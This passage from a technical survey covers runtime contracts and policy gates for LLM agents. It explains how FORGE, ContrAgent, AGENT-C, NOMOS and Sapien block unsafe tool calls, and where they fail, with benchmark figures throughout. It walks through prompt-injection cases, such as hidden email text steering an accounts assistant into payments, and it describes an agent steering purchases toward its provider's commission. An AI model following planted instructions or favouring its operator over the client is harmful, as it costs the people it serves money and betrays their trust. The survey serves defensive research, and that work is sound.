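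Better logging wouldn't have helped with AgentDojo, because the user writes only one message, at the start of each run, and never gets a chance to approve what the agent proposes. STAC's users write several messages, but only three of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the agent must ask before it changes anything, and 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%) contain the user's permission before the change. We can therefore infer little from the high rate of false alarms about whether the rules would work well at a company whose managers do approve things.

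Sorting tools into risky types also caused errors. Kekatos and colleagues first counted any tool with "ack" (for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval. That pattern matched "slack", so when an agent invited someone to a Slack workspace, the monitor recorded an approval and stopped flagging violations for the rest of that run. Before they corrected this and a similar mistake, the rules caught only 61.6% of successful AgentDojo attacks.

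### Comparing data across calls

Even without approvals, a log can contain enough to separate a good payment from a bad one. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the payee's account number appears among the past transactions. In the attack, it appears only in the text of an email. The calls are the same, but a rule can compare the payee with the earlier results:

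□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

A payee counts as known if an earlier record lists it as the sender or recipient of a payment. A similar rule for email requires the recipient to appear in an earlier directory or calendar entry. The table compares each rule with the general rule for the same type of action.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: every payment needs approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
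| Banking: the payee must be known | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: sending data out needs approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: the email recipient must be known | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 banking runs and 46 office runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the payee rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs that the general rule had flagged. It couldn't have flagged any new ones, because it only adds an exception to the general rule. This exception removed nearly half of the false alarms on GPT-4o's banking runs and lost about one detection in nine. The payee rule would still flag a payment to an honest new supplier.

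Records of where data came from can themselves be falsified, so a gate needs to protect them as carefully as its rules.

To make richer rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

| Fields | What they let a rule check |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | Time limits, and whether events belong to the same session |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | Who did what, to which object, and for whom |
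| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where a value came from and whether to trust that source |
| `approval_id` | Which approval covers this call |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | What the call changed |

The software that runs the agent has all of this information when it makes a call, so recording it is easy. But an `approval_id` column stays empty if nobody can approve anything.

### Datalog rules over provenance

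The payee rule follows a single value. The text of an email can draw on many sources at once, some of them several steps back. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a gate that records provenance as a graph. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and results, and an arrow runs from each event to the later events that may depend on it. The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

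```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Suppose the accounts assistant reads an invoice from a stranger, looks up the company's bank details and then tries to email an outside address. The invoice is untrusted input, so the first rule marks it as tainted. The second rule passes the mark along each arrow until it reaches the email, however many steps that takes. The next two rules do the same for the bank details. The email now has both marks and an outside recipient, so the last rule blocks it.

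FORGE assumes that each reply depends on every message the model received, without trying to determine which ones actually influenced it. Once the assistant has seen both the invoice and the bank details in one conversation, these rules block every later email to an outsider, including a note that the payment is on its way.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared a strict policy, which forbids consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the context, with a finer one. The finer policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In all four settings below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

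| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, finer policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The finer policy stops nearly as many attacks as the strict one and lets the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. It still blocks about a quarter of the tasks that the agent completes without a gate.

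FORGE can also require approvals. MALADE is a system of five agents that assess whether a drug causes a particular health problem. Palumbo and colleagues required a supervisor's approval before an agent could read official drug labels, and each approval covered only one session of one agent. Without this requirement, the agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials. With it, they still made 40 unauthorized requests, but FORGE blocked every one. The agents reached the correct answer in all 15 trials either way. The average trial took 67 seconds with the requirement and 59 without it, mainly because a blocked agent had to obtain approval and try again.

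Like any gate, FORGE depends on complete mediation and accurate facts, and it monitors only the parts of a program that developers have connected to it. It needs a policy before the run starts and doesn't write a new one for each task.

### Contracts with assumptions

Datalog rules like these can require something to have happened before a call, but not afterwards. ContrAgent, the system that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe, allows both. Each of its contracts has two formulas. The assumption covers the agent's environment, for example that a policy service supplies valid refund limits. The guarantee covers the agent's own calls, for example that it never issues a refund above the limit. During a run, the contract is in one of three states:

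- Idle: the assumption has failed for good, so the agent no longer owes the guarantee.
- Active: neither formula has failed for good.
- Fail: the guarantee has failed for good while the assumption has not.

ContrAgent blocks a call that would take a contract out of the active state and reports the formula responsible. This extends Meyer's division of fault from one call to a whole run.

To check a call, ContrAgent keeps only the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied. For "no refund before a policy check", the whole formula remains until the agent makes the check. After that, nothing remains and refunds are allowed. ContrAgent blocks a proposed refund if it would make the remaining formula false. The work per call doesn't grow with the length of the history.

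Blocking alone can't enforce a rule such as "after every refund, send a confirmation", because the agent could still send the confirmation later and so hasn't broken the rule while the session is running. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation never comes. If the rule requires the confirmation to be the next action, ContrAgent can block any other action.

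Xiao and colleagues constructed four violations in which every call also occurs in a permitted run, such as a third transfer under a limit of two. ContrAgent caught all four. However, one of their formulas is described as requiring a new confirmation before an agent that has read untrusted text sends anything. The published formula requires only some confirmation before the first message, so a confirmation from before the agent read the text would satisfy it.

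They also tested live agents on SOPBench, which gives agents written procedures to follow in seven settings, including a bank and a library. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it didn't carry out.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash with | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in its prompt | 64% | 94% |
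| A second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks because it refused too much, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% under prompting but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. But when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs from many models, the contracts caught only about 75% of them. The researchers attribute nearly all of the misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover.

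The choice of rules also seems to explain a large difference on R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled records of agent behaviour. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records. ContrAgent, with contracts derived from the benchmark's own list of risks, flagged 87.0% of them, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. A company that writes its contracts before it knows the risks shouldn't expect to do as well.

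Breaking a rule isn't always harmful. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded τ²-bench runs in which Claude 3.7 had achieved the right result. In 97% to 99% of them, the agent broke the policy at least once by sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which a customer might never notice.

### Asking a solver whether the run can still comply

AGENT-C, from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, represents the history and the rules as one first-order formula and gives it to a solver. One of its rules for a shop's customer service requires the agent to identify the user before it reads an order. With t and t′ standing for positions in the history, the translation has this form:

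∀t. (call t reads order o → ∃t′ < t. call t′ found a user who owns o)

Before a call runs, AGENT-C adds it to the history and uses the solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If the solver finds one, the call can run. Otherwise, AGENT-C discards the call and has the model generate another. If AGENT-C can read the model's token probabilities, it can back up to the point where the model chose the tool. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again.

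The solver can detect a dead end before the agent reaches it. If one rule requires an email after every transfer and another forbids all emails, AGENT-C would reject the first transfer, since no continuation could satisfy both rules. ContrAgent checks each contract separately during a run, so it has to find such conflicts in advance.

On τ-bench, agents with AGENT-C followed the rules in every run and completed none of the 34 harmful tasks that the researchers had added. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 29.4% of the harmful shop tasks. A correct checker should produce full compliance, because the researchers scored the runs against the same policy they had translated into rules. The share of ordinary shop tasks completed also rose, from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5. But a task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the policy,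 so part of the gain may come from that definition.

In AGENT-C, the agent has an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, whose only effect is to record that the user agreed. The solver can prove that the agent called this tool before the change, but not that the user said yes. An approval that a manager enters on a separate page doesn't have this weakness.

The three systems differ mainly in what they keep and what they can require:

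| | FORGE | ContrAgent | AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | A graph of events and possible influences | Unfinished formulas, counters and stored values | The full list of calls, results and relevant state |
| Decision | Derive "deny" or "allow" from Datalog rules | Update each formula and block if it becomes false | Search for a continuation that satisfies every rule |
| Can it require a later call? | No | Yes | Yes |
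| Reported cost | Typically under 1 millisecond per check | 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds per check | Average task time rose from 333 to 480 seconds with one open model |

The three systems' success rates aren't comparable, because the tests used different models, attacks and rules. For the accounts assistant, any of the three could enforce the payment and deletion rules with a counter and a list of approvals. FORGE's graph is well suited to the rule about emails that mix a stranger's text with bank details.

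### Contracts that hold with a probability

The systems so far treat every violation alike. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, divides a contract for a whole session into hard clauses, which the agent must never break, and soft clauses, which it may break briefly if it recovers. "Never exceed the spending limit" is hard, while "keep a professional tone" is soft. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the contract promises compliance only with a certain probability. It has three parameters:

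- p is the minimum probability that each promise holds.
- δ is the share of soft clauses that may be false at any one step.
- k is the number of steps the agent has to recover if more than that share is false.

An agent satisfies the contract over a session of a given length if both of these are true:

P(every hard clause is true at every step) ≥ p

P(every excess of soft violations ends within k steps) ≥ p

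With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1, k = 3 and ten soft clauses, the assistant must break no hard clause in at least 95% of sessions. One false soft clause is always acceptable. If two are false at step 7, at least one must be true again by step 10, and the assistant must meet every such deadline in at least 95% of sessions. These two guarantees are separate, so the share of sessions that meet both could be as low as 90%.

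Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The probability that it complies at all 100 steps of a session is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent recovers from 95% of its violations, the chance of an unrecovered violation is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per step, and at most 0.05 over 100 steps. The probability that the agent recovers from every violation is therefore at least 95%.

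The two percentages measure different things. Even with recovery, about 63% of these sessions contain a violation. That may be fine for a lapse in tone, since the next message can be more polite, but it wouldn't be for a payment, so spending limits belong among the hard clauses.

Bhardwaj also models drift, the tendency of an agent's behaviour to move away from the contract during a long session. Drift grows at a constant rate α, and enforcement reduces it at a rate of γ times its current level. The two balance when drift equals α/γ. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.1, drift settles around 0.2, and doubling γ halves it. This result depends on the assumption that enforcement corrects more strongly as drift increases.

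In 1,980 sessions with seven models, Bhardwaj's software detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that the comparison runs missed, unsurprisingly, since those runs had no contract to check against. Compliance with hard clauses ranged from 88% to 100%, and the recovery success rate from 17% to 100%. The software therefore doesn't always prevent hard violations, and "hard" describes how serious a violation is.

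When agents work together, the chance that they all keep their contracts also depends on whether they tend to fail in the same sessions. If ten agents each keep their contracts in 95% of sessions and their failures are independent, all ten keep them in about 60% of sessions. The figure is 95% if they always fail together and 50% if no two ever fail in the same session. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* therefore drops the assumption of independence and measures how the agents' failures are related.

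## Where contracts come from and how they turn out wrong

An engineer could write the accounts assistant's clauses in an afternoon, but a company with hundreds of tools may want software to produce them. Contracts come from five main sources, and each tends to produce a different kind of error.

### Rules written by hand

An engineer reads the company's policy, works out which tools each sentence concerns, and writes a formula or a short function for each sentence. The engineer can also use knowledge that isn't written down. The typical error is leaving something out, which is hard to notice because a missing rule never blocks anything.

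In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi wrote 16 rules by hand for the airline tasks in τ²-bench and nine for the retail tasks, to count how often agents broke the benchmark's policies. They then had a language model review 160 of the agents' calls and checked the 77 where it disagreed with the rules. Most of the disagreements were mistakes by the model or differences of interpretation, but three were violations that the rules had missed. In one, the agent sent a refund to a card that the policy didn't allow. In the other two, it exchanged an item for itself. Adding two rules for these cases raised the measured violation rate of the gated retail agent from 3.3% to 6.9%, so the original rules had missed about half of the violations that got past the gate.

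People also disagree about what a policy means. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, report that two annotators sometimes disagreed even on whether a sentence stated a permission, a prohibition or another type of rule. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The airline policy requires a customer's "yes" before any change, but one "yes" could cover a single change or everything the agent has just listed. An agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes on the first reading and 36.8% on the second.

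### Contracts inferred from web conventions

Ribeiro's software can generate some GLACIER contracts from a service's OpenAPI document. These contracts are based on the usual meanings of POST and DELETE, so a record must be absent before a POST and present afterwards, and present before a DELETE and absent afterwards. Ribeiro calls them "sound" but "intentionally partial".

For the accounts assistant, the generator might infer that a payment must exist after a successful `POST /transfers`. It couldn't infer the list of approved payees or the limits of 500 and 1,000, because these are company decisions, not web conventions. An engineer has to add such clauses and can start from Ribeiro's catalogue of common ones.

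The contracts are sound only if the service follows the conventions. One of the four services that Ribeiro examined, an online shop, broke so many of them that the generator could infer nothing. Another returned success codes even for malformed requests, so a postcondition that expects code 200 means little there. Ribeiro counted faults in the services, so the experiments don't show what share of the necessary clauses the generator finds.

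### Contracts learned from documentation and logs

*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to infer what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The model may receive only the tool's name, or also its description, schema, documentation and traces (records of the state before and after past calls). Software then converts the model's answer into a fixed vocabulary and rejects terms that don't fit.

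Babu and Iyer tested the method on 100 invented tools whose correct contracts they knew. The table reports F1, which combines precision and recall and has a perfect score of 1. The first four rows show averages over several models, and each row after the first uses the evidence from the row above plus some more.

| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
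| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| Schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| Documentation and traces (Claude Opus 4.8 only) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Giving the model schemas and documentation made the preconditions almost perfect but the effects worse. In a typical error, the model read that a calendar search returns a list of events and recorded "list of events" as the search's effect. The tool that changes an event needs an event identifier, and under the learned contracts nothing had supplied one, even though a trace shows the identifier appearing after the search.

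Babu and Iyer used the contracts to decide which tool to show the agent next, rather than to block calls. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the contracts from documentation alone, the correct tool was visible at 84.1% of 283 steps, and the agent had no tool at 7.8%. When it had traces, the correct tool was visible at every step. With those contracts, agents completed 98.0% of tasks, compared with 99.0% with the correct contracts and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

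These results probably overstate how well the method works. The traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so they showed the effects those tasks needed. A real log may lack a rare effect or contain years of bad practice. It also records what a tool did, which is a poor guide to what the company allows. If the assistant has never paid more than 300, the log can't show whether the limit is 300 or 500.

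### Gates compiled from written policy

A written policy contains limits of this kind, and a language model can translate it into rules. But *PolicyKG* (2026) lists three typical errors when a model does this directly. The model invents names that don't exist in the company's data, confuses "must", "may" and "must not", and uses different terms each time it runs.

The NOMOS compiler limits what the model can write:

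1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can use only conditions from a list for which a person has already written the code, such as "the fare is basic economy". It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code checks each proposal against the tools' schemas, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps the rules that win a majority vote.
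4. The compiler outputs the rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The model made 79 proposals for the airline and 53 for the shop, including many duplicates. The final gates contained ten rules for the airline and five for the shop. The table counts the proposals that could not have worked as written.

| Defect | Airline | Retail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | "Authenticate the customer first" blocks the lookups that authenticate customers |
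| The rule demands confirmation for reading | 5 | 0 | The agent needs the customer's approval to check a flight's status |
| The rule needs an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | A rule about insurance covers the tool for changing flights |
| No tool can satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 | The rule requires authentication, but the airline has no tool for it |
| The rule covers every tool for no clear reason | 11 | 2 | A rule about compensation also covers unrelated tools |

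When Yu and colleagues switched off all these checks on a similar set of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't function. One retail rule would have blocked every conversation at the first step. A much stronger model made two of the same kinds of error.

With the checks on, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, but the agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. Its task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In retail, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and task success hardly changed. The compiled airline rules did at least as well as the 16 handwritten ones, with which the agent completed 42.8% of tasks.

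The typical remaining error is a policy clause that never becomes a rule. The compiler proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop policy's twelve. Other translation methods check directly for such gaps. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that each written requirement has at least one formal rule, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has a critic send a draft back to the model until the draft is good enough.

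### Policies written for one task

A company's policy has to cover every task, so it allows payments to all three suppliers even when someone has asked the assistant only to summarise the inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system that writes a new policy for each request. The model that writes the policy receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't influence the policy.

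A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. For "Pay Hale Plumbing's latest invoice", it might be:

```
read_email(sender="office@hale.example")@inv .
transfer(to="Hale Plumbing", amount=PREDICATE(matches_invoice))
```

The dot means "then", and `@inv` saves the result of the first call. `matches_invoice` is a short function, also written by the model, that compares the payment with the saved invoice. The agent can't pay before it has read the invoice, or pay anyone other than the payee on it. If a request depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, such as "Do the tasks on my list", the policy can leave a gap that Sapien fills once the agent has fetched the list.

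Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The policy ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, while a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the policy ruled out 65% of attacks with one model and the list ruled out 32%. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, which was most of the running time.

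Policies can be too strict or too loose because the model writes them before seeing the data. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury", so it blocked the correct booking. Another specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. A third misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted.

A policy based on a request also can't restrict what the request leaves open. Yu and colleagues found this when they ran Progent, which also writes its rules from the user's task, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 16 of 288 runs, all with requests such as "pay the bill, like last month" that didn't name the recipient's account. The NOMOS gate blocked payments to the attacker's account in those tasks because its written policy allowed only recipients whom the user had named or who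 already appeared in the account's history. The same rule blocked a legitimate payment to an account whose number appeared only in the bill. The company could require each of the accounts assistant's payments to satisfy both its standing contract and a policy for the current task.

### The contract a call needs

None of these sources guarantees that a contract contains everything it should. Someone who reads the code can list the checks in it, but a missing check leaves no trace. When Weng and colleagues compared the constraints that model calls need with those the code enforces, they addressed this problem by dividing the work among four model agents that saw different information:

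1. The first read the code and described the job that each call does, but not how the code does it.
2. The second saw only this description and derived the constraints that the job needs. It included a constraint only if it could give a concrete failure that the constraint would prevent, and only if the constraint wouldn't reject legitimate results.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforces.
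4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Human reviewers checked every step, either in full or by sampling. Another team might still choose somewhat different constraints, because deciding what a job needs takes judgment.

Of the 2,699 necessary constraints, the code failed to satisfy 63%:

| What the comparison found | Share of necessary constraints |
|---|---|
| The code covers only some cases | 39% |
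| The code has no such constraint | 15% |
| The code permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| The code enforces the constraint too late or too weakly | 4% |

Programs fell short most often in checking the model's reply, where they left 72% of the necessary constraints unmet. They tended to check a reply's form but not its meaning. For example, STORM, an article-writing system, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a reply of "no" in lower case approves it.

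Weng and colleagues judged only 290 of the 1,697 gaps exploitable, and in 114 of those the missing constraint would have blocked or limited the attack. These 114 came from 60 distinct weaknesses, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. A small change to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and closed 23 of the weaknesses completely. The number of gaps is therefore a poor measure of risk, and a developer with limited time should start with replies that choose actions or run as code.

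### Too weak, too strong or about the wrong thing

A contract can be too weak and allow calls it should block. Suppose the company's policy lets the assistant make a payment only if a member of staff has asked for that payment, but a compiler turns this into "a member of staff has asked for some action". If a member of staff asks the assistant to email Ostrom Cleaning about Friday, the gate will then accept a payment to Hale Plumbing that nobody requested. One of the NOMOS gates had the same flaw. The policy required the user to have requested the calendar event, but the rule checked only that the user had requested some change. The user had asked for an email, so the gate allowed an event that came from a planted instruction.

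A contract that is too strong blocks calls it should allow. To prevent double payments, an engineer might forbid paying the same supplier the same amount twice. Ostrom Cleaning charges 300 every month, so after the assistant pays the January bill, the gate blocks the payment for February.

The third fault is a formula that precisely checks the wrong thing. Suppose the policy is to pay only for finished work, and the formula requires the invoice's date to be in the past. Hale Plumbing bills in advance for a boiler service, and the gate allows the payment before the service is done. Ostrom Cleaning finishes a job on the 10th but dates its invoice the 30th, so the gate blocks a payment that the policy allows. The gate compares the dates correctly both times, but the invoice date doesn't show whether the work is finished. Moving the date limit would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

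In one extreme case, a telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The NOMOS compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate.

### Why verification doesn't catch a misread policy

A proof can establish that a gate evaluates its formula correctly on every input, that two formulas don't contradict each other, or that no call can break an invariant. These are all relations between formal objects. The policy is a paragraph in English, so someone has to translate it before a prover can compare the formula with it, and the misreading occurs in that translation. The telephone company's rule, for example, passed all the compiler's static checks.

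Comparing two sets of rules doesn't necessarily reveal mistakes either. The airline's policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights, but another clause lets them change the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both kinds of change. Yu and colleagues' handwritten rules contained the same misreading, so when tested on recorded calls, they also blocked all 228 calls that the compiled rules had blocked.

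Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, found a similar weakness in a gate that evaluates every call with two separate engines and makes no decision if they disagree. Shaw made 350 small changes to the engines' code, one at a time. The engines disagreed on at least one test in 66% of the changed versions that would load. But five of the changes were in code that both engines shared. In those cases both engines gave the same wrong answer, and only a test with the expected answer written down revealed the mistake.

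### Testing a contract

The most basic test is to run the contract on calls that someone has already judged. The company could take last year's correct payments as known-good calls and write a few known-bad ones. Each bad call should break only one clause. For example, a transfer of 1,200 breaks both the single-transfer limit and the daily limit, so the gate would still block it if one of those clauses were missing.

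Suppose the engineer starts with four tests. The contract should allow a first payment of 450 to Hale Plumbing. It should reject a first payment of 700 to Hale, a payment of 100 to an unapproved supplier, and a payment of 400 when 700 has already been paid that day. The contract gives the right answer each time, but that doesn't show whether the tests would reveal a mistake in it.

Mutation testing checks whether a contract's tests would catch a mistake in its formula. The engineer makes one small change to the formula, producing a mutant, and reruns the tests. If no result changes, the mutant has survived, and the tests may be missing a case.

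| Change to the contract on `transfer` | Do the four tests notice? | A call that reveals the change |
|---|---|---|
| `exists` becomes `for` in the payee clause | Yes | Any payment to an approved payee, which the gate now blocks |
| The daily limit ignores the new amount | Yes | 400 after 700 that day, which the gate now allows |
| `amount <= 500` becomes `amount < 500` | No | Exactly 500, which the gate now blocks |
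| `amount <= 500` becomes `amount <= 600` | No | 550, which the gate now allows |
| `amount > 0` disappears | No | −50, which the gate now allows |

Three more tests would catch the survivors. Some mutants survive because they don't change behavior. If the tool accepts only whole numbers, `amount > 0` and `amount >= 1` are equivalent. In Shaw's experiment, which changed the engines rather than the policy, 25% of the loaded mutants survived every test, and some of those may have been harmless too.

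The tests should also go through the gate as the company has installed it. Shaw ran the same cases through four places where a gate can intercept a call. At one of them, a coding agent's hook, any whole number of about nine quadrillion or more caused an error before the call reached the policy. Depending on the settings, the hook then either blocked the call without recording a decision or failed to stop it. The policy was correct and would have denied Shaw's example call.

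None of this helps if the person writing the tests has misread the policy. Habib and colleagues therefore translate each formal rule back into English and ask a model whether the original sentence states it. Five structural tests in an earlier version of their system caught only 9.2% of the meaning errors the researchers planted, such as a rule that gave access to a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed only an identifier. The translation check, together with a few simple rules, sent 10.5% of 714 sentences for human review and found 26 of the 31 that contained errors.

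The last test is to audit what each rule blocks, which is how Reddy and colleagues discovered that their baggage gate was nearly always wrong. Before installing a gate, Yu and colleagues replay its rules on recorded runs of an agent without one. For each tool a rule covers, they count the calls that the rule would have refused in successful runs. The telephone company's rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, but none of the 44 calls that restored a customer's line. The engineer should therefore remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the tool that restores lines.

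The replay flags only rules that refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, so it missed the misread airline rule, which refused a smaller share. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by reviewing individual refusals. All 15 calls that the rule refused in their sample were attempts to change only the cabin, though a second model flagged 11 of them for other reasons, such as the price. Auditing refusals can reveal only rules that block too much. To find rules that block too little, someone has to review the calls that the gate allowed.

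## Why a contract cannot tell a good purpose from a bad one

Suppose the company corrects every mistake in its contract, so that each clause checks exactly what its author meant. The assistant can still issue a call that satisfies all the clauses for a bad reason, and a cleverer formula over the same facts won't stop it. With history included, a gate computes its verdict from four inputs:

verdict = g(operation, arguments, visible state, recorded history)

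The agent's purpose isn't one of the gate's four inputs. If two runs have the same inputs, but the agent is doing what the user wants in one and something harmful in the other, g returns the same verdict for both because it is a function. The gate therefore either blocks both calls or allows both. Adding chance doesn't help. A gate that randomly blocks 30% of the calls with these inputs will, on average, block 30% of the harmful ones and 30% of the useful ones.

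This argument applies only where two such runs can occur, and many bad purposes change one of the inputs the gate checks. A contract can distinguish purposes only through such changes. For example, a thief who wants the company's money has to get their own account into the `to` argument, and the payee clause blocks that call without anyone identifying the thief.

### One payment, three purposes

One morning, the account holds 12,000 and the company has paid nothing yet that day. The assistant issues `transfer("Hale Plumbing", 400)`. This call has at least three possible explanations.

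Hale may have repaired the boiler and billed 400, which the user asked the assistant to pay. Or an email may have contained hidden instructions to send Hale a deposit of 400 for work nobody ordered. Or the user may have asked the assistant to get a blocked drain cleared, and the assistant may have chosen Hale's offer of 400 over Ostrom Cleaning's offer of 250 because Hale pays a commission to the company that provides the assistant.

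| Reason for the payment | Preconditions | Balance afterwards | The company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice that the user wanted paid | All true | 11,600 | 0 |
| Planted text | All true | 11,600 | 400 |
| A commission for the provider | All true | 11,600 | 150, if the two firms' work is equally good |

Ciliberto and colleagues describe the commission problem in general terms. When a client hires an agent that another company runs, the agent may favour that company's products over better ones when it shops for the client. The client may have no way to inspect how the agent chose.

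The company could try to make this motive leave a mark. If the service kept a list of quotes for each job and `transfer` named the job, a precondition could require the assistant to pay no more than the lowest quote:

`for q in res_body(GET /quotes/req_body(@){job}) :- req_body(@){amount} <= q.price`

This clause blocks the payment of 400 because Ostrom offered 250. It also blocks an honest assistant that chose Hale because Hale could come today and Ostrom couldn't come until Friday. If Hale had been cheaper, the clause would have allowed the payment despite the commission, and the company would have lost nothing from the assistant's bad motive.

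The rating clause in the family's travel contract has the same limit. If Hotel Belvedere had been rated 7 and its price had fitted the budget, the travel agency's agent could have booked it for the commission. The clause protects the family from bad hotels, which may be all they need, but it doesn't ensure that the agent looks for the best one.

### What more information would change

The gate could also store the user's messages and every email the assistant reads, and allow a payment only if the user has asked for it. This would stop the deposit, because the request for it appears only in the hidden text.

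But the gate must then treat all runs with the same longer record alike. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay Hale's latest invoice, and an invoice for a boiler repair arrives from Hale's usual address. Perhaps the plumber repaired the boiler. Perhaps the plumber never came, and someone at Hale hopes nobody will check. The user's message, the invoice and the call can be identical in both cases. To separate them, the company needs a record of finished work, an invoice number among the arguments of `transfer`, and another precondition:

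`exists w in res_body(GET /finished_work) :- w.invoice = req_body(@){invoice}`

The missing repair is now detectable, but a member of staff has to confirm every job, and the clause is only as reliable as those confirmations.

Adding a record splits the runs that look alike to the gate into smaller groups and never merges groups, so the gate can still do everything it could do before. But it must still give every run in a group the same verdict. The argument fails only when the record is enough to determine whether the call is good. For example, if the rule is to pay no invoice twice, a complete list of past payments with invoice numbers is enough. But even a complete list of quotes can't show whether the assistant chose Hale for the commission or for the earlier appointment.

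Provenance adds the source of each value to the record. It could reveal that the request for a deposit came from an email instead of the user, but the amount in a genuine invoice also comes from an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even authenticated provenance establishes only where something came from, not that it is safe or correct. An invoice sent from Hale's real mailbox has authentic provenance even if the work was never done.

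Labels also become less informative over a long run. Systems such as FORGE assume that each reply depends on everything the model has read, so every value eventually carries every label (label explosion). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests instead measuring how much an input influences the model, for example by removing it and checking how the model's likely actions change.

Such a test could show that the accounts assistant doesn't make the deposit when someone removes the hidden text. But it also doesn't make the intended payment when someone removes the genuine invoice. The test can show what a payment depends on, but dependence on outside text doesn't distinguish bad payments from good ones. In the commission example, there may be no text to remove, because the provider could have trained the preference into the model.

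The company could make an exception for text it needs by treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, which security researchers call endorsement. For example, it could endorse invoices from Hale's address for payments but not for changes to the payee list. This would let the assistant work, but someone has to decide which invoices to endorse, and the invoice for imaginary work would qualify.

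### Asking the agent why

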